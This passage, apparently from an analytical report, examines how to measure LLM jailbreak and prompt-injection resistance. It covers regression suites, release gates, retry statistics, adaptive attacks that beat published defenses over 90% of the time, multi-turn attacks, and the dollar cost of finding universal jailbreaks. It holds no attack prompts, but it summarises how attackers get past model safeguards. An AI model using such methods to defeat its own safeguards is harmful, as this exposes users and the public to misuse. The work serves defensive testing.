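Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) included a small jailbreak test in an early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, first plainly and then with a popular role-play jailbreak, and labelled the responses by hand.

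| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

The jailbreak had become much less effective against GPT-4 but still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5. The test can't show why GPT-4 improved. OpenAI may have trained it against this widely shared prompt or made it more cautious in general, and the drop on plain questions suggests at least some general caution. Because the test included only one jailbreak, the 47-point fall is weak evidence of GPT-4's resistance to others.

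Hosted models still change under a fixed name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 behaved very differently in early October than in mid-August when tested through the same API, although the product and version hadn't changed. The paper concludes that such shifts make safety benchmarking practically useless. That conclusion is too strong, because the shift was found by repeating a test, but each result does soon go out of date.

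A change in the model being served may be very brief. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes putting questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day for about a month. On six days in September, the model gave a different date for the end of its training data. On those days its comments were also about 16% longer and it rated proposed reforms lower, though its ratings of presidential actions changed little. A model's account of its own training data is unreliable, but the other changes make it likely that Anthropic served a different model or configuration on those days. A monthly test could easily have missed the episode.

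*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of important cases and past failures that would run automatically whenever a company changes its model version, prompt templates or main documents. The aim is to catch problems such as weakened refusals, not to force identical wording. Those triggers are sensible, but they miss changes a provider makes to the model silently, so a company that relies on a hosted model also needs to run the suite on a schedule.

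In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) suggest that companies block an update until it passes tests grouped by type of risk. In their exploratory trials, the grouped tests found regressions that overall scores missed. But blocking an update works only while the old version remains available, and four of the five models that Ma and colleagues studied already had retirement dates in 2024.

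### Choosing the prompts

A prompt that worked once may have succeeded by chance, so the tester should run each candidate several times on the vulnerable version before adding it to the suite. The tester can also use the resulting success rate to work out how many runs each later test needs. If the weakness returns at full strength, the tester needs five runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more successes from a prompt that works half the time, nine runs for one that works 30% of the time, and 29 for one that works 10%.

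The suite should also contain reworded versions of each jailbreak, which the developer keeps out of training. Otherwise a model could learn to refuse the exact text of a jailbreak but remain vulnerable to slight rewordings. Kaplan writes most of his test questions in six wordings and treats the six as one unit in the statistics, because their results are related. A jailbreak suite can do the same. If the model blocks the original prompt but not its rewordings, the patch is too narrow.

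Each reasoning setting that users can choose needs its own run of the suite. When Kaplan trained one model on data with increasing shares of harmful examples, its answers shifted steadily with reasoning off but looked almost unchanged with reasoning on. A suite run only in the default setting would have missed most of that change.

### Why the results need their own line

A high block rate on old jailbreaks shows that earlier fixes still work, but it overstates resistance to new attacks because the model may have trained on these prompts. Older models look worse than they should because testers chose prompts that had worked against them, as in OpenAI's Astra comparison. A chart comparing old and new models on the same regression suite will exaggerate progress for both reasons.

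The same bias appears in a prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic uses, whose attacks came from a public competition. Anthropic warns that scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with other models' scores because competitors developed attacks against that model. It gave the same warning about its own Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an earlier comparison.

When a suite pools old jailbreaks with fresh attacks, the overall attack success rate depends on the mix. Suppose 1% of the old prompts succeed against a model and 20% of the fresh ones do. A suite with 100 of each has an attack success rate of 10.5%. If the developer then adds 300 more patched prompts, of which 1% succeed, the rate falls to 4.8% although the model hasn't changed. OpenAI avoids this problem on Astra by reporting old and new jailbreaks separately.

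### Setting a release gate

A release gate is a rule that stops a new version from going out until it passes a test. It can raise a false alarm, blocking a version that is no worse than the one in use, or it can miss a weakness that has returned and let the new version through.

The simplest gate for a suite of 100 prompts runs each prompt once and blocks the release if any attack succeeds. If every prompt has the same independent chance of success, a model with a true ASR of 0.1% passes 90% of the time, a model at 1% passes 37% of the time, and a model at 3% passes 5% of the time. The gate therefore stops most models with an ASR of 3%, but if a developer's current model has an ASR of 1%, the gate would also block 63% of releases that leave the ASR unchanged.

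A developer can measure this problem by running the current model through the gate repeatedly. Kaplan calls a comparison of two samples from the same model a "null test", since any difference must be noise. Chen and colleagues did something similar with an opinion survey. They ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, and even at a setting that kept randomness low, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

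The gate's behavior depends on more than the average ASR. If one old jailbreak works every time and the other 99 never do, the average is also 1%, but the gate catches the problem every time. A regression suite exists to find this kind of failure, so the table includes the harder case of a single jailbreak that has returned and works half the time.

| Chance that the model passes | Every prompt works 1% of the time | Every prompt works 3% of the time | One prompt works half the time, the others never |
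|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, no successes allowed | 37% | 5% | 50% |
| One run each, up to two successes allowed | 92% | 42% | 100% |
| One run each, a success counts only if one rerun also succeeds | 99% | 91% | 75% |
| Five runs each, blocked if any prompt succeeds at least twice | 91% | 43% | 19% |

Allowing two successes nearly eliminates false alarms for the model at 1%. But it lets any one or two old jailbreaks return, even if they work every time, which defeats the purpose of the suite. An allowance makes more sense for a group of similar, less serious prompts.

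Rerunning only the prompts that succeeded reduces false alarms but increases misses, because a rerun can only turn a failed test into a passed one. It never helps with a jailbreak that happened to fail the first time. Software teams often rerun "flaky" tests this way, meaning tests that pass and fail without any change to the program, and doing so takes very little compute. But a team that reran each successful attack until it failed, up to three tries in all, would catch a jailbreak that works half the time in only 12.5% of cases.

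Reruns are more useful for judging how reliably a successful prompt works. If a prompt works 1% of the time, ten more runs will most likely produce no successes, while a prompt that works half the time will produce about five. The developer can hold the release during these reruns. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that can promote, hold or roll back a version. Over four weeks, it marked two versions for rollback. The system measured general quality, and its results were confirmed by an analysis of the same gate, so this is only weak evidence that such a gate would work for jailbreaks.

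Running every prompt five times is the only rule in the table that reduces both false alarms and misses of the single returned jailbreak. It lets more models through at a uniform 3% than the strictest rule does and takes 500 runs instead of 100. Grouping prompts by severity can reduce the number of runs. Anthropic rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find them. If 20 of the 100 prompts are severe, the developer could run those five times each and block the model if any succeeds twice. The developer could run the other 80 once each and block the model if more than two succeed.

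This regression test needs 180 runs. If every prompt works 1% of the time, the model passes 93% of the time. If every prompt works 3% of the time, it passes 48% of the time. The test misses a severe jailbreak that has returned and works half the time in 19% of cases, the same rate as with 500 runs. However, a less serious jailbreak can return unnoticed, and the developer has to judge severity correctly beforehand.

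How strict the test should be depends on how much harm a miss would do. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) once people have them. The developer can fix a hosted model later, so an occasional miss does less lasting damage.

MLCommons, an industry association that makes AI benchmarks, includes release gating in its jailbreak test. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines a "resilience gap" as the share of safe responses to ordinary prompts minus the share when known jailbreaks are added to those prompts, and recommends setting a maximum gap for each type of harm before release. The gap separates the effect of the jailbreaks from the model's general safety, but relying on it alone is risky. If safe responses fell from 95% to 88% on ordinary prompts and from 85% to 82% under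 attack, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 6 even though the model got worse on both. The gate should therefore also set a minimum share of safe responses under attack.

### Saturation and growth

A benchmark saturates when most models score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would replace Agent Red Teaming (ART), a prompt-injection benchmark with 19 scenarios, because Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. By July, it had dropped ART from its published results. The replacement has 28 scenarios and includes coding and computer use. In the new benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Those rates leave little room for improvement, so the new benchmark may soon saturate too.

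Saturation matters much less for regression testing. When every attack in a suite fails, the developer has the result they want, and any later attack that succeeds is easy to notice. It is reasonable to stop using ART to compare models, but its attacks could still reveal a broken patch. The same is true of an old jailbreak suite that no longer shows differences between models.

A gate that allows no successful attacks becomes stricter every time someone adds a prompt to the archive, even if the model stays the same. If each old prompt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the model passes 90% of the time with 100 prompts but only 37% of the time with 1,000. Removing near-duplicates helps, as does requiring repeated successes before blocking the model.

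### Leakage into training

*GuardVal* (2025) uses the term "false safety" for good scores that come from test prompts leaking into a model's training data. It recommends continually generating new tests for each model. Leakage is a serious defect in a suite meant to estimate resistance to new attacks. In regression testing, however, the developer may have trained on the prompts deliberately, so refusing them is the intended result. The model may have learned to refuse only those prompts, so rewordings of them have to stay out of training.

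MLCommons keeps a practice set for developers and a hidden official set in its general safety benchmark. The first version of its jailbreak benchmark took its prompts from the practice set, so it lacks the protection of hidden prompts. Even hidden prompts become a little more like training data each time a developer sees which ones succeeded and adjusts the model in response. Successful rewordings should therefore move into the known part of the suite, and new ones should replace them in the hidden part.

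### Keeping versions comparable

Changes to the test can look like changes to the model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of the 61 malicious coding prompts. In July, it reported 89.42% for the same model and attributed differences from earlier documents to "evaluation updates". Opus 4.8's score on permitted requests rose from 94.84% to 99.82%, while the scores for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 didn't change. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with ten runs of each prompt, two tests of an unchanged model would rarely differ by more than about 3 points.

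Whether a new model looks like a regression depends on the baseline. Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious prompts, which is 6.2 points below Opus 4.8's June figure but only 0.4 points below its July figure. The July figure is the better baseline if Anthropic ran both models on the updated test. Comparing Opus 5 with the June figure could have raised a false alarm.

Anthropic's test of harmful computer-use tasks is easier to follow because its 112 tasks didn't change between the two documents. The refusal rates for the four earlier models that appear in both documents match to two decimal places, so Anthropic probably carried the old results forward instead of rerunning the test. That is fine as long as nothing else in the setup changed, and rerunning one older model would be an easy way to check.

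If the prompts change, the tester needs to run both the old and new models on the revised suite before comparing them, preferably prompt by prompt with a paired test. Goel and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the benchmark, judge and model along with every prompt and response. For conversation tests, the tester also needs to record which model plays the user, because a different one could change the results. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 in that role in some of its tests.

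Saved responses are especially useful when the judge changes, because the new judge can score the old model's answers without anyone running that model again. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel out if the same judge scores both versions of the model, unless the versions differ in a way the judge fails to detect. But a judge that runs on a hosted model can also change without notice. Scoring the same batch of saved responses before each release would reveal this.

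A change in a model's output style can look like a new weakness, even when the judge stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4's code exactly as the model wrote it, and the share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4's refusals also shortened over those months, from about a paragraph of explanation to a brief apology. A jailbreak judge that relied on the longer wording could have counted the new refusals as successful attacks.

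## The case that fixed suites say little about real attackers

A real attacker whose first jailbreak fails can reword it, try a different approach or send it again, and only one attempt has to work. A fixed suite doesn't follow up on a refusal in this way. On this view, a block rate on old prompts can have a narrow error margin and still be a poor guide to risk, because the margin doesn't cover the new prompts attackers will write, which are the source of the danger.

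Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 warns that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Andy Zou makes the same complaint in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's public attack competitions. He reports that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks on AI agents, mostly prompt injections, also worked on other models. A suite collected on one model can therefore make another model look much safer than it is against someone devising new attacks.

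### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defenses, the reported attack success rates were near zero. When the team attacked each defense with a method chosen to suit it, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

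In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly sends a prompt to the defended system, scores the response and uses the score to write the next prompt. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways. One used the model's internal calculations to find changes to the prompt that would help the attack, one trained a language model to write attacks, and one altered the best attacks from each round. The fourth relied on human attackers, more than 500 of whom joined an online competition.

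Two of the defenses try to stop prompt injections by making the user's request stand out from the surrounding text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection test, succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on example injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. An adaptive attack beat Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense that also relies on training, on every HarmBench request. Attacks still succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters.

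Part of these jumps probably comes from making more attempts. An adaptive search tries each test case many times and needs only one success, while a fixed attack typically gets one try or a few. Comparing people with software calls for the same caution. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attack never worked, the automated search broke 69%, and the human attackers broke 100%. But a scenario counted as broken by the humans if any one of them succeeded.

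Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests one who also knew how the defense worked. Against MELON, a defense that runs the model twice and compares its actions, that knowledge raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. The experiment shows that the defenses could be beaten, but it doesn't show how many ordinary criminals would manage it. The 12 defenses tested also don't include the layered classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic run around their own products. The experiment does establish that a defense can have a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list and still provide almost no protection against a determined attacker.

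### Success within *k* attempts

Retrying is the simplest way for an attacker to adapt, and testers can measure it directly. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, predicted about twice as many broken scenarios as Anthropic found in its coding test. The formula makes the same kind of error on the Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. The benchmark's attacks grew out of a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government institutes for AI security. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least some of the time. Anthropic's version of the benchmark has 28 new scenarios and uses attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic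 published the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt and within 15.

| Prompt injection | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula's results are too high in all three rows, and rounding in the one-attempt figures is too small to explain the difference. The formula gives every scenario the same chance of success. If attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol instead worked 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22, the average for one attempt would still be 3.1%, but the rate for 15 attempts would be 19.4%, close to the reported figure. Once an attacker has broken one of the six weak scenarios, further successes there don't raise the rate, and retrying never helps in the other 22.

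The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* overestimates the success rate after *k* attempts whenever scenarios differ in difficulty. Its curve flattens as *p* rises, so its average over easy and hard scenarios is lower than its value at the average *p* (Jensen's inequality). A one-attempt rate therefore gives only a range for the rate after *k* attempts. The top of the range is the formula's result, which is exact if every scenario is equally hard. The bottom is *p*, which is the rate if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 attempts, the range runs from 3.1% to 38%.

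In early December 2026, the front page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed the chance that a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons "within one attempt". The figures were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The front page gave no corresponding figures for repeated attempts, and readers can infer little about those from the single-attempt rates. Astra's 1.4% rate for chemical weapons is consistent with a rate after 50 attempts anywhere from 1.4% to 51%.

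The same page does give totals for a public competition that Gray Swan held in November. Participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the models 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed on 0.3% of attempts. If it received an average share of the messages, it was still broken more than 600 times. Most attackers are much less persistent than a crowd of this size, but the results show that a low break rate per attempt does little to protect a model that anyone can attack as often as they like.

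The 15 attempts in the prompt-injection benchmark come from a stored list, and nobody revises an attack after seeing it fail. The benchmark is therefore a fixed suite, but its results include the effect of retrying. Any tester with several attacks per harmful request could report results this way. Doing so would answer the objection that fixed suites leave out retrying, but not the objection that real attackers learn from failed attempts.

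### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

An attacker with a script can make thousands of attempts, and testing every prompt in a suite that many times is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that predicts the result of those repeated attempts from a smaller test.

SABER gives each harmful request its own chance of success per attempt. It assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The tester makes *n* attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that best explain the counts. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that the attacker has still not broken is then approximately

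Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The unbroken share shrinks slowly when α is small, because a small α means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero.

The version that worked best starts from the measured result at *n* attempts and uses the curve only for the remaining distance:

ASR after *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

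If an attacker has broken 60% of the requests after 100 attempts at each and α is 0.2, the predicted unbroken share falls from 40% to about 25% after 1,000 attempts at each, which gives a per-request attack success rate of about 75%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts to predict the rate at 1,000, and missed the measured rate by an average of 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 published errors average 1.66.) The worst prediction was 82.5%, when the measured rate was 88.6%. With only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error was 2.9 points.

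A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, missed by 12.04 points on average. Its errors were all underestimates, because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. If the real chance is 0.5% per attempt, 100 attempts will produce no successes 61% of the time, but 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one.

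The results also show that a test with one attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to spelling and capitals did worse than a trained attack generator on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random method had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the generator, according to the same judge.

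SABER still needs the counts for each request, which published tables rarely include. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol's two published rates in the prompt-injection benchmark, 3.1% and 20.0%, aren't enough to tell which of two patterns is closer to the truth. A Beta distribution with α = 0.146 and β = 4.56 reproduces both rates and predicts 43% after 200 attempts. The pattern with six weak scenarios fits nearly as well but can never go above 21%.

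The experiment's evidence is also limited, because both models were small or fairly old by the time of the paper and the main predictions covered only ten times as many attempts as the tests used. Feng and colleagues say that a fit describes only the tested requests, attack and judge. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, 63% of requests will show an apparent success after 1,000 attempts each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. SABER also assumes that attempts are independent, so it predicts the results of an attacker who keeps trying but doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

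### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker who exchanges several messages with a model can adjust each one to the model's earlier replies. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared this kind of multi-turn attack with single prompts on 15 closed models, counting two settings of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast separately. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the models together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells a product for protecting AI systems.

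| ASR per attack | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical results on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite had one of the weaker results on single prompts but the best multi-turn result of all 15 models. For eight of the 15, the rate differed by more than 15 points between the two tests, rising for five in the multi-turn test and falling for three. Grok's multi-turn rate was also far lower with reasoning on.

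The downward gaps are a reason to be careful with the others. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after the first, so allowing more turns shouldn't by itself make a model harder to break. The two tests must also differ in some other way, most likely in their prompts. Conley and Chang say that Cisco's team chose many of the prompts because they were hard to resist, and that the results are comparative rather than causal. Because the tests differ, the 22-point rise for GPT-5.4 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of allowing more turns.

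The margins of error are also too narrow. The multi-turn test used about 466 attacks per model, taken from only about 97 conversations. Treating the attacks as independent gives GPT-5.4 a margin of about 4 points either way. If all the attacks in a conversation had the same outcome, the margin would be nearly 9 points. The large gaps between models would still hold, but the order of the seven models between 11% and 17% would be unreliable.

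Cisco concludes in its summary of the study that companies have to put protection outside the model, and names its own product as an example. The test can't support that conclusion. Conley and Chang measured models without the content filters and instructions that products add, so they have no evidence about how well such protection works. The test gives much stronger support to their narrower conclusion that a low attack success rate on single prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversation. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models also found success rates two to ten times higher in multi-turn attacks.

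### Hours and dollars

If a skilled attacker eventually succeeds against every model, the success rate is 100% for all of them and can't be used to compare them. Some testers therefore measure how much work each attack took.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies measures a model's defenses by how long his colleagues needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets accurate, harmful help over many exchanges. Such a technique is much more useful to a criminal than one offensive reply. The team needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. It had broken every model it had tried, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown this improvement.

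Davies calls the measure "pretty rough", and his examples show why. His team got the 10-minute result with a public attack it already knew, so that figure mostly reflects the time needed to try an existing attack. The team had six more months of practice when it tested the later model, which would tend to make the improvement look smaller than it was. Times also vary within one model. On one system, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because the developer had put its effort into biology. The talk dates from around the time of GPT-5, so these times are old.

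*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them automatically. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand of the resulting prompts against four models and looked for attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It then estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one.

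Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every subject area, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack that worked for cybersecurity alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. That figure is a lower bound, much like the limit a tester gets when no attack in a suite succeeds. It depends on how far FAR.AI searched, and the true cost could be far higher or, for a better attacker, lower.

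The dollar figure is easier than a block rate to relate to a real person's means. The spread across models, from $58 to more than $14,000, also matters because an attacker who fails with one model can move to another. But FAR.AI's toolkit consists of known techniques, and FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, so the test is closer to a very large suite of old attacks than to the work of an inventive human. FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

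### What the fixed suite does better

The main counterargument is that an adaptive test measures the attacker as well as the model. In Gray Swan's November competition, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but a company that hired five of the participants as testers could get very different results depending on which five it hired. Nobody can exactly repeat a human expert's week of work, and the expert would be better at it the second time.

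Adapting the attacks causes the most trouble when comparing models. If the attacker adapts separately to each model, every model faces different prompts, and one may do worse because the attacker had a lucky idea. If the attacker adapts to one model and then reuses the attacks, the other models have an advantage. Anthropic's prompt-injection test in coding environments has a version of this problem, because Gray Swan's automated attacker learned on an earlier set of models and Anthropic then used it against newer ones. Attacks succeeded on 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8, and the lower rate could be partly because the attacker was trained on older models. Nasr and colleagues similarly avoid ranking the 12 defenses, because they evaluated each one with the test from its original paper.

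Adaptive tests can also be harsher than real attacks. Anthropic points out that the attacker in its test practices on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup, and repeated failures may lead the provider to notice and close the account. This is a fair defense of a hosted model with good monitoring, but not of an open-weight model, because an attacker can practice on a private copy for as long as they like.

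Adaptive tests are often small too, so their results also need error margins. In Anthropic's test of prompt injection in computer use, the attacker broke Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios. The 95% Wilson interval for that success rate runs from 1% to 31%.

A successful attack is strong evidence in both fixed and adaptive tests. If a public jailbreak works, anyone can copy it, however unrealistic the test was. Davies' 10-minute break and the FAR.AI breaks that took the least effort both relied on public techniques, some of which FAR.AI says a person could find with about 15 minutes of searching. A good fixed suite would catch many such weaknesses with very little effort. The two kinds of test differ most in value when every attack fails. A clean result on a fixed suite rules out only the old prompts it contains, while a week of failure by skilled attackers, who can also find weaknesses nobody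 has written down, is some evidence that a new jailbreak would take a lot of work.

A fixed suite is better than expert testing at showing whether the model has changed. Davies says that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenses have improved. If experts took seven hours to break last year's model and three to break this year's, the new model may be weaker or the experts may be better. Rerunning the same prompts on both models holds the attacks constant.

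## Whether the verdicts and the prompts support the rate

Error margins, regression tests and adaptive attacks all rely on a count of successful attacks. If the judge recorded successes that weren't real, or the prompts asked for nothing harmful, a larger sample won't correct the count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons like these. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately ("measurement validity").

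They explain the first condition with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survived for two years and 40% on the old one survived for three, nobody would call the new treatment better on that evidence, however many patients took part. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, which is a separate problem.

### Different quantities under one name

An attack's success rate per request depends on how many tries each request gets. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. Their attack collected 392 answers to each request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The older attack got one answer per request. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least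 once in 392. We therefore can't tell from these two figures which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 answers per request at each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the answers became more random. With more randomness, the attack succeeded less often on many requests but occasionally succeeded on others that the model had almost always refused. This helps an attacker a lot if they have 49 tries, but not if they have only one.

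Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries per request, against a baseline in which each plain request got one try. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone as an attack by putting the same 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one answer as harmful. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and very random settings can produce garbled text that a judge may mistake for a harmful answer, so 83% could be too high. Even so, a baseline should get as many tries per request as the jailbreak it is compared with.

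The number of tries can reverse a ranking. When Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, an older open model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 tries, and one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with a single try. With a limit of five tries each, the fictional attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the limit on tries may not explain the whole reversal.

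Two scores from the same benchmark can also measure different things. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HarmBench results on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard come from plain requests, graded by the leaderboard's own classifier. The original HarmBench adds 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. A model could therefore have a high block rate on the HELM version and a low one on the original.

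### Requests that break no rule

The 160 requests in the Chu study, ten for each of 16 categories, were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. With no jailbreak at all, the tested models answered between 31% and 52% of them, and in some categories the rate reached 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult-content category included questions about how to use dating apps successfully and how subscription sites charge customers.

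Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's rules against political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The high rate is therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

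Harmless requests in an attack suite also inflate the block rates of overcautious models. Suppose 20 of a suite's 100 prompts are harmless. A model that handles every prompt correctly will have a block rate of 80%, while one that refuses everything will have 100%. If the suite has a few hundred prompts or fewer, a tester can avoid this by checking every request against a written policy before the test.

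### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Whether a judge's verdict is correct depends on the definition of a successful jailbreak. GPT-4.5's one failure in the Holistic AI audit counts as a successful jailbreak under Holistic AI's rule, but would be a false positive under a rule that requires harmful content.

Once the tester has fixed the definition, two numbers describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. On average,

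observed ASR = true ASR × sensitivity + (1 − true ASR) × false-positive rate.

If 1,000 attacks have a true ASR of 1%, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% would correctly flag nine of the ten real successes and wrongly flag about 20 of the 990 failures. The observed ASR would be about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes would be false. The same judge would understate a true ASR above about 17%, because missed successes would then outnumber false ones.

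False positives also make progress harder to see. If the developer halves the true ASR from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.4%. If a model refuses all 100 prompts in a regression suite, this judge will still record at least one success 87% of the time, so a release gate that allows no successes would block most versions of a perfect model.

A comparison between two models is safe from these errors only if the judge makes them equally often on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures for the first model, but 76% and 16% for the second, the observed ASRs are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an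 error that was rare with other models. Grader errors also affected the results when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true ASR:

true ASR = (observed ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease. In the example, it gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%.

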